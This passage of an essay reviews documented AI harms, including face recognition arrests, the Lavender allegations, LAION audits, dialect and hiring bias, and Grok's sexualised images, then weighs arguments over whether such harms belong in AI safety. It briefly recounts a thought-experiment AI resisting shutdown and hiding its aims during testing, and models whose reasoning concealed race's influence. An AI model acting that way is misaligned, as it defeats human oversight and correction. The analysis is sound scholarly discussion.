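The scandal is very good evidence that a state discriminated against parents with foreign backgrounds, but weaker evidence of how much harm the model added. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were victims. Researchers would need to know how many of those parents staff would not have checked without the model to work out its share of the harm. Critics with a sociotechnical view could reply that the model and the law were parts of one system, since an extra check ruins a family only if the law punishes small mistakes so severely.

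### The Lavender allegations

The most serious claims concern the war in Gaza, and far less of the evidence is public. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. According to these officers, the army checked a sample and found about 90% of the system's choices correct. They said some of them then spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

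The officers also said that in the early weeks of the war, commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If this is true, people set that limit, and strikes within it would have killed many civilians even if every identification had been correct.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently under international law.

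The six sources said they had used the system, and their accounts agreed on the main points. But the sources were anonymous, and no independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its records. Multiplying 37,000 by the 10% error rate gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, if the army's sample was representative. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the marked people it attacked, so this figure cannot be treated as a count of deaths.

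### Would people have fared better without the software?

Police almost certainly wouldn't have arrested Angela Lipps without a face recognition search of photographs from across the country, because a detective in Fargo would have had no reason to think of a woman in Tennessee. But he might have arrested somebody else, perhaps because a bank clerk picked the wrong face from a line-up. Witnesses made such mistakes long before face recognition existed. So a list of people whom police arrested after false matches can't show whether the software raises or lowers the total number of wrongful arrests.

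The same problem arises in the Dutch case, where officials who suspected organised fraud also asked for information on claimants by nationality. If the tax authority had scrapped the model and let those officials choose the files, it might have discriminated just as much.

Researchers could investigate this by comparing police forces that adopted the software at different times, or by withholding its results from a random selection of minor cases. Either way, police would have to record every search and every mistaken arrest, by ethnicity and sex. British forces run more than 300,000 searches a year, but inspectors found the forces generally could not show that the software had improved their performance. The Home Office credits live cameras with helping in 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in a year, but it would need a similar comparison to show how many of those people officers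 would have caught anyway.

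## How well documented is harm from generative AI?

Far fewer court records document harm from generative AI, the software that produces text and images on request, than harm from face recognition. Most of the evidence about its biases comes from experiments in which researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as the name on a job application, and compare the answers. These experiments show that models treat groups differently, but which group they favour can depend on the prompt, and hardly any of the experiments follow a real applicant who missed out on a job. The evidence is much more direct for sexual images made without consent, because the image itself harms the person in it.

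### Whose words do the models learn from?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that a bigger collection of web text is not necessarily more varied. They traced how text gets from a writer into a training set and found that each step favours people who are already heard more than others.

Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet. Developers then collect only part of it. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that users had posted on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Some older people write blogs about age discrimination, but few other sites link to those blogs, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Finally, developers filter what they collect. One widely used dataset leaves out every page that contains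 any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. The list includes "twink", so the filter also removes pages that gay men wrote for each other.

Collecting more text in the same way doesn't make it more representative. If two-thirds of the people who post links are men, ten times as many links will come from roughly the same mix. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to choose what text to include and collect only as much as they could document. They also warned of "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating attitudes from old text after a social movement has changed how people talk.

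This argument is convincing about who writes the training data but less conclusive about what the models do. Bender and colleagues claimed that white supremacist and misogynist views are more common in the data than in the population, but they inferred this from who posts and what gets filtered, without measuring it. Developers' later training also changes what chatbots say. Gebru's former colleague Margaret Mitchell still makes the basic argument. In The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, she says that marginalised people are less represented in the data "from the get-go", and that models therefore serve them worse.

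### Birhane's audits of LAION

Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because most companies keep their training data secret. LAION, a non-profit, however, published huge lists of image links and captions from the web, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared a LAION dataset of 400 million images with one of two billion. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that made up the two datasets, about 16 million captions. They used a program to estimate how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at a particular group, and counted every caption that scored above 50% on any of the three.

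The share was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger one. The difference is fewer than five captions in every 10,000, but the larger dataset is so big that 0.344% of it comes to about eight million captions.

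LAION's filter for sexual and other unsafe images checked only the pictures, not their captions. A separate program classified the captions of 0.24% of the images that passed the filter as probably hateful, and about 6% of those it flagged. Some inoffensive photographs had captions describing sexual violence against women.

Birhane and colleagues' conclusion that scale makes hateful content worse goes further than their data. LAION had also loosened its rules for the larger dataset, accepting captions that matched their images less closely, and Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause. If it was the cause, a large dataset with a stricter filter might contain no more hate than a small one. The count also depends on what the program classifies as hateful. It gave a 90% score to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers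 would call hateful and others an ordinary partisan headline.

### Labelling faces as criminal

A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), examined what models learn from this data. It tested 14 models that score how well a caption fits a picture, using photographs of 597 consenting, paid participants who had stated their own race. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each photograph, the models divided their confidence between eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. Nothing in such a photograph shows whether someone has committed a crime, so "criminal" is always a mistake.

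When the training data grew from 400 million to two billion images, the larger models became 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal and 69% more likely to do so for a Latino man. In the smaller models, these probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. The models became less likely to label people as apes as the data grew.

More data made one racist error rarer and had opposite effects on another. The result for larger models is weaker than it looks, because they were three versions of a single design and only one was trained on the bigger dataset. But other work points the same way. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data more closely reproduced the snap judgements people make about faces. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a web dataset separate from LAION, reported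 that its best models also misclassified a significant proportion of people as criminals.

### What became of the datasets

In December 2023, Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION's datasets, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION withdrew the datasets. In August 2024, it published a new version of its largest dataset (LAION, 2024) after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child protection organisations. LAION thinks many of those links were already dead. Researchers must now give their affiliation to download the new version.

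The clean-up did not change whose faces the dataset shows. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed nearly 80,000 faces from the new version. White people made up 50% to 60% of them. Men made up about 60% according to one face analysis program and more than 70% according to another. Men were overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones.

These figures come from software that predicts race and gender from a face, a practice Klein and D'Ignazio reject. The two programs gave conflicting results on whether the dataset contained too few Black women or slightly too many. Both showed large white and male majorities, so those conclusions are fairly safe.

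### Judging people by dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he usually works. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, tests how language models judge people who speak it.

The researchers took texts in African American English and wrote the same content in standard American English. They then gave a model each text with a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this is…", and compared the probabilities it assigned to various adjectives as the next word. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first text and 1% after the second. The ratio is two, so the model associates the dialect with laziness. The researchers averaged the logarithm of this ratio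 over many pairs of texts. The average is positive for words the model links to African American English and negative for words it links to standard English.

The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English to insulting adjectives and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

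When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about Black people, the newer ones gave much more positive answers. Training on people's ratings of answers had made the open prejudice milder but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. A company that tested its chatbot only with questions about "Black people" would have concluded that the training had worked.

The experiment is better evidence of what the models associate with a dialect than of how often those associations harm anyone, because courts do not use GPT-2 to sentence murderers and would never convict someone on the basis of one casual sentence. The findings matter more for software that reads what people write in their own words, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants. The models tested are also several generations old, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots.

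Later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Bui and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* and found that these models also attached negative traits to dialect speakers. But the bias was stronger when the prompt said that someone spoke a dialect than when the person merely used it, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found. A likely explanation is that developers have trained models not to insult Black people but have not thought to do the same for speakers of German dialects such as Bavarian.

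### Which applicants do the models prefer?

Hiring experiments work the same way. Researchers give a model CVs that are identical except for the name, which may be more common among Black or white Americans, or among men or women. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found bias against Black applicants and women in models that rank CVs by how closely the text matches a job description. White-associated names ranked higher in 85% of their tests, and women's names in only 11%. In some comparisons, Black men's names ranked lower every time.

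An and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They had five chatbot models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but Black men lower than everyone else. The effect was modest, a difference of one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. Testing race and gender separately could have hidden the penalty for Black men, as in the General Motors case.

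In other experiments, models favour the groups critics worry about. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time, and had an even stronger preference for whichever candidate the prompt listed first.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much the prompt affects bias when language models screen job candidates. With a simple prompt, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. It returned when the prompt included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring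 Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models could infer an applicant's race from details such as the college they had attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race had played any part.

Several things could explain why the results conflict. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure similarity between texts, which developers do not usually train to be fair, whereas chatbots have had a lot of this training and may overcorrect. Small preferences also affect the results differently depending on whether the model scores each CV, chooses between two or accepts only the best tenth. Names are also an imperfect proxy for race, since they can suggest class or age too.

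A model's advice can also depend on the race or gender suggested by the prompt. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 for advice on questions such as how much to offer the seller of a used bicycle. It tended to suggest worse outcomes for people with names common among Black women. Adding a relevant number, such as an estimate of the item's value, often removed the difference, while extra description without a number had inconsistent effects. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found large gaps in the pay that models told men and women to ask for. In one example, though not necessarily a typical one, a model advised a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $280,000.

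Together, these studies contradict the claim that language models always discriminate against Black people and women. Employers still have reason for concern, because a model that rejects a man because of his name treats him unfairly, whether he is white or Black. A preference for Black applicants is a poor way to correct for discrimination by human recruiters if nobody chose it and it may reverse when the employer switches to another model. An employer can find out which groups its own system favours only by testing it with the prompt it uses.

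### Sexual images made without consent

Image generators harm people more directly, and most of those people are women. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 files on public websites that adapt an image generator to produce pictures of one particular person. People had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of the files the researchers analysed, 96% targeted identifiable women, from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

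Making such a file takes as few as 20 photographs of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Many of the descriptions made clear that the files were meant for pornography, though not every file is. Download counts don't measure how many images people made with the files.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, made even this much effort unnecessary. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and it published the results as public replies. A woman could post an ordinary picture of herself and find an altered version underneath it minutes later.

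The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. Only about a hundred pictures in the sample appeared to show children, enough to indicate the scale but not the exact number. The group reviewed the images without their prompts, so it could not say how many showed real people who had not consented. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

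xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but left the abuse available for a fee. In mid-January 2026 it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested this soon afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok still sexualised most of the pictures, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented.

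Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Both asked whether the company had assessed and reduced the risks before it released the feature. This question is familiar in AI safety, although here the danger came from a product working much as its users wanted.

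Before generative AI, making fake nude pictures took skill and time. Deselaers and Heard, writing in Daily Maverick, cite a UN Women survey of women journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Seventy per cent had experienced online violence, and almost a quarter had faced abuse involving AI. Some respond by censoring themselves, so the harm can also reach their readers. These women are more exposed than most, so the figures should not be applied to women in general.

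### When protective filters penalise the people they should protect

Companies try to prevent abuse with toxicity classifiers, programs that score how offensive a piece of text is. They use them to clean training data, block chatbot answers and moderate posts. The classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, who are usually poorly paid and often don't know who wrote the text. A labeller who does not speak African American English may mistake a friendly remark for an insult, and the classifier then learns to repeat the mistake on millions of posts.

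Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Filtering text with word lists can have a similar effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined a dataset filtered with a list of 400 words. They estimated that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English but only 6% of those in English associated with white Americans. The filter was meant to protect readers, but it also left later models with less African American English to learn from.

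The same thing can happen when developers modify a finished model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that methods for making a model less toxic also made it worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The methods had taught the model to avoid words that appear in insults, even though people also use those words to talk about themselves.

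Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developer wants. It relies on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Mire and colleagues (2025) tested several reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. The models were about four percentage points less accurate on African American English than on standard English, and often scored an answer in standard English higher than one with the same meaning in African American English. A chatbot trained on these scores will tend to answer in standard English even when users write in African American English, without anyone having asked which they prefer.

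Silva and Oduro list further papers, published between 2020 and 2025, which found that detoxification, hate speech classifiers and alignment training harmed racialised users. Deselaers and Heard report that in 2024 Meta's automated moderation removed photographs of Himba women in traditional dress, a ban that was later overturned.

Birhane's audit of LAION has the same weakness. As far as she and her colleagues knew, nobody had studied how the program they used to detect hate speech handled different varieties of English, so some captions it counted as hateful may have been harmless African American English.

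These findings don't justify removing the filters, since Black people, women, Muslims and transgender people are among the most frequent targets of online hate. A developer can instead measure how often a filter blocks harmless text in each dialect, just as testers measure false matches in face recognition. Better labels also help. When Sap and colleagues told labellers that a tweet was probably in African American English, or that its author was probably Black, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

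## Why do critics say these harms belong at the centre of AI safety?

Critics give at least five reasons why AI safety should deal with wrongful arrests, biased language models and similar harms, but they don't all support the same claim. The weakest claim is that AI safety should include work on these harms, which a safety institute could do by hiring one person. A stronger claim is that the harms deserve the same treatment as catastrophic risks. That could mean an equal share of the budget, an equal say for the people who suffer the harms, or only that the institute judges every project by the same standard. The strongest claim is that the harms should be central, so that the institute starts from them when deciding what to measure, whom to consult and what to fund first.

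### What the word "safety" covers

The simplest argument is that AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and a wrongful arrest after a false face match is such a harm, so preventing these arrests is part of AI safety.

Hardly anyone denies that the arrest is a harm, so the argument depends on its definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend that definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and call it the Safety Conception. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first defines the field as preventing harmful consequences of AI, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk.

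Governments have used the broad sense too. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination under its principle of safe and effective systems, as Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety*. In a speech a year later, quoted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), then US vice-president Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities.

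Since people use the term both ways, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best. They want one that explains what established safety research has in common and helps to reduce harm.

Critics argue that a definition of AI safety limited to catastrophe doesn't describe the research well. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and their methods usually work the same way whatever the harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained similar material.

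A narrow definition could also leave more harm unprevented, because funders would not consider some good projects. If two teams ran the same experiments on a current model, only the team that presented its results as a lesson about future systems would seem to be doing safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) add in *AI Safety for Everyone* that people who doubt predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general if they associate safety with those predictions.

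Some people find the broad definition of AI safety absurd. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complains that it confuses human survival with whether an image generator draws enough women in headscarves. His example is trivial, and a serious harm such as six months in jail would have been harder to mock.

Critch and Krueger (2020) make a more careful distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call fairness and accountability "non-safety issues" because many such problems do not immediately threaten anyone's body or property. That reason doesn't apply to the case of Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint and who lost her home and car. But Critch and Krueger also use a separate term, "existential safety", for the work they care about most. That seems reasonable,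 because naming one kind of safety work doesn't imply that other harms aren't safety problems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument also counts against any separate field for existential risk, whatever its name, but it is less convincing there. They imagine a research community that ranks all its projects by how much harm each would prevent, but nobody knows how to compare a clearer benefits form with a method for detecting deception in a model that doesn't exist yet. With such an uncertain ranking, giving specialists their own budget could prevent more harm than making everyone compete for the same one.

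Even if the broad definition of AI safety is accepted, it only includes these harms and doesn't make them central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge all projects on their merits, which is equal treatment in a minimal sense, and they accept that work on catastrophes should come first if it prevents more harm. They suspect it won't, but give no estimate.

They also leave much of what critics care about outside safety. In their view, questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people AI has already harmed. So testing Detroit's face search for false matches would count as safety work, but asking whether residents should have had a vote on buying it might not.

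### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House blueprint, published an editorial in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* At the time, AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products, and Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson argued that AI safety's mostly technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and future dangers.

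Their title suggests a further argument. At present, AI companies, government institutes and research non-profits mostly decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. People notice losses they might suffer themselves more readily than other people's, so their definition will probably leave out some serious losses. The people who bear those losses should help write the definition.

Silva and Oduro apply this to frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies specify which dangerous capabilities of their strongest models will trigger which safeguards. Companies wrote these internally, without consulting the communities their models affect. Most of the frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who worries more about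 extinction than about problems such as biometric surveillance because, he said, these other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is dead.

Silva and Oduro draw on Wynter to argue that anti-Blackness, the lasting devaluation of Black people throughout a society's institutions, is already a catastrophe. It served to justify slavery and colonial rule. In their view, people who leave it out of their definition of catastrophe have only some people's deaths in mind.

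The best reply is that extinction, unlike any other loss, would kill everyone, from a content moderator in Nairobi to a chief executive in San Francisco. Critch and Krueger focused on it partly because people broadly agree that human survival matters, whereas lesser catastrophes are more open to dispute.

This argument justifies worrying about extinction, but it is a poor defence of the frontier frameworks, because most of the events they cover would not cause extinction. Companies wrote their frameworks to prevent events such as a terrorist using a chatbot's help to make a chemical weapon that kills a thousand people. But if a hospital algorithm shortened the lives of a thousand Black patients over ten years, most frameworks would not require anyone to act.

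A company could answer that an attack is sudden and irreversible, while a hospital can correct its software and patients can sue. Those differences matter, but the patients would first have to discover what had happened, and they currently have no say in how much weight those differences are given.

The argument shows a flaw in how companies reached the definition, which gives them a reason to check it but doesn't prove it wrong. Wider consultation also might not produce the answer critics expect. Black Americans and Kenyan data workers have as much reason as anyone to fear an engineered pandemic, and some might rank it as their first concern. The argument therefore supports equality in the sense of an equal say over what counts as a catastrophe.

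Silva and Oduro go further and argue that nobody can achieve safety while anti-Blackness remains. If they are right, anti-Blackness belongs at the centre of AI safety. But to agree with them, a reader would have to accept most of Wynter's history, not just notice who wrote the frameworks.

### The hospital algorithm

Safety researchers have long worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective very effectively. Critics point out that some systems have already harmed people this way, and conclude that researchers should study these cases to prevent the failures they fear. The best-known case involves an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care.

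Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes have few places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out, so hospitals use software to decide which patients need one most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm through its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

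The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This was because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

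Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect of a correction. They compared white patients just above the automatic cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No hospital could make these swaps in practice, because they depend on illnesses recorded after the algorithm has made its prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again leaving out race. They tested each one on patients it had not seen, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores:

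| What the new algorithm predicts | Share of highest-scoring patients who are Black |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of this group. It also involved little loss of accuracy, since each of the three algorithms was reasonably good at predicting what the other two were trained to predict.

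Review by doctors did much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while enrolling those whom the new algorithm predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

This case resembles Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, as Kasirzadeh (2024) retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning people into paperclips. In both cases the system does what its objective specifies, which isn't what people needed from it. Making the system better at its task doesn't help, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have passed over sick Black patients.

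The two cases differ once someone tries to correct the mistake. Bostrom's AI might kill people to stop them switching it off, or seize resources for its goal. The hospital algorithm only produces a number, so Obermeyer and colleagues could train a replacement with a different target without worrying that it would hide its real aims during testing. Critch and Krueger warn that methods which work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security".

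The comparison also leaves out much of what makes the hospital case unjust. Obermeyer and colleagues think the manufacturer's choice was reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. If saving money was the hospital's main aim, the algorithm did what its owner wanted, and the patients' problem was that the owner's interests differed from theirs. A new target also wouldn't remove the barriers that had kept Black patients from getting care. A safety researcher who studies the case only for lessons about badly chosen objectives could ignore both problems.

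So this argument supports including such cases, but only while researchers can learn something from them. If a video game turned out to be a better place to study badly chosen objectives, the argument would give researchers no reason to keep studying hospitals.

### Could many small harms add up to a collapse?

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh cites this as an example of a common habit of separating the two kinds of risk, and thinks the habit is a mistake.

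Most writers on existential risk from AI imagine a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions could weaken a society until an event it would once have survived permanently destroys it. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

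She argues, roughly, that AI can damage economies, governments and public trust in ways that seem tolerable one at a time, but that damage to one spreads to the rest because they depend on each other. With enough damage, a society loses its ability to recover from shocks. She concludes that even someone who cares only about existential catastrophe has a reason to prevent smaller harms.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to respond. Riots follow, and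 regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that damage spreads than that it lasts. Most economies recovered, partly because the same connections helped spread vaccines and information.

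She also considers the objection that the process is too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should develop simulations and look for early warning signs. That may be a good research programme, but nobody can yet say how close any country is to the point of no return, or whether such a point exists.

The Dutch benefits scandal supports both sides of the argument. Discriminatory decisions, some of which began with a model, helped to bring down a government, so harm to a minority can have national consequences. But after an election two months later, the same four parties formed the next government under the same prime minister.

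For critics, a bigger difficulty is that most of the harms they document would matter little under this argument. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her story focuses on those that could affect whole societies. It includes discriminatory profiling, but a cyberattack sets off the final collapse, and safety researchers already worry about cyberattacks. Police could wrongly arrest a few dozen Black people a year for decades without bringing the country any closer to collapse. Harms to the smallest and least powerful groups would probably count least, because a state can mistreat them without much danger to itself. Critics think the arrests matter because of what they do to the people arrested.

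Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention" to how social risks grow into existential ones. This goes further than asking for social harms to be included in AI safety, but it covers only the harms that could contribute to a collapse. She also wants different institutions for the two kinds of danger. International bodies would control the most advanced systems, much as they try to limit nuclear weapons, while a network of regulators would watch for damage building up in particular sectors.

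### Learning from accidents

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation identify what could go wrong with a machine, estimate how likely it is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They study the machine together with its operators and the rules they follow. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, several researchers, including Roel Dobbe and Deborah Raji, have suggested that AI safety should build on the older field of safety engineering.

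Critics' last argument is that preventing accidents requires evidence from the people who use a system or suffer from its mistakes. Accidents usually happen in use, through some combination of software, people and rules. Laboratory testers see only the conditions they thought to create, whereas users and those harmed see what happens outside the laboratory.

Road safety is a useful model for AI safety. For much of the twentieth century, American carmakers and officials blamed crashes mainly on bad drivers. In the 1960s campaigners, most famously the lawyer Ralph Nader, argued that a car's design affected whether people survived a crash. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Regulators then used records of real crashes alongside laboratory tests.

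Those records showed that women who wore seat belts were more likely than men to be seriously injured in comparable crashes. For decades, testers had relied mainly on dummies built like an average man. An engineer who looked only at test results would have had no reason to suspect a problem. An AI developer who never breaks down error rates by group is in the same position.

Face recognition supports the argument too. After the software picked out Angela Lipps, a detective reportedly ignored the tattoo on her neck. A laboratory test could have measured how often the software returned the wrong face, but not whether a detective would overlook such evidence.

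The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society at Stanford observes that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge to contribute. The centre acknowledges that their precise role is still an open question. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a 2023 meeting between safety and ethics researchers that the centre co-hosted.

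Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer evidence that AI safety already resembles traditional safety work. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found research on immediate problems such as noisy data, attacks on models and the safe control of machines. But they searched for machine learning papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and "robust" is a common word in statistics. They also excluded papers that applied only to one very specific use, which might rule out a study of a single hospital algorithm. So the review shows that technical safety research is broader than its reputation, but it doesn't show that safety researchers pay much attention to discrimination.

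Someone who worries mainly about extinction can reply that car designers improved their products after thousands of fatal crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous AI agent. These are good reasons not to rely on accident reports alone, but weaker reasons to ignore them, since small failures can warn of larger ones.

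A Black patient who missed out on extra care because of the hospital algorithm had no way of knowing that a healthier white patient had received it. She could have described her illness and her difficulty in getting appointments, but only researchers with access to nearly 50,000 patients' records were able to find the bias. People who suffer a harm often know its effects best but may know very little about its cause. Safety researchers therefore need to collect their testimony and check the data for harms that nobody has reported.

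The argument supports giving affected people a central role in how researchers find out what goes wrong with systems already in use. It doesn't settle how much of a safety budget should go to addressing the harms they report.

### What would make these harms the first priority?

Critics need a further premise to put present harms first when resources are short. They could use Birhane's principle that ethics should start from the people a system harms most. That would put Lipps ahead of a company that loses money in a cyberattack, but not obviously ahead of people who might die in an engineered pandemic, since they could be the worst-off of all.

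Critics can also argue that work on present harms is more certain to help. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure what happened when they changed the algorithm's target, whereas it is very hard to show that any piece of research has made a future catastrophe less likely. If two problems are equally serious, a funder should usually prefer the one it knows how to fix. But a funder that always chose the work with the most measurable results would repeat the hospital's mistake of treating what is easy to measure as a stand-in for what matters.

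## Do AI safety research and policy leave these harms out?

Narrowly defined AI safety research almost never mentions race, and most AI companies' frontier safety frameworks do not list discrimination as a trigger for action. Both statements are well supported, but they depend on which papers and policies count as "safety". Laws against discrimination also apply to AI, but a critic who reads only documents with "safety" in the title will miss them.

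### A count of 69,290 papers

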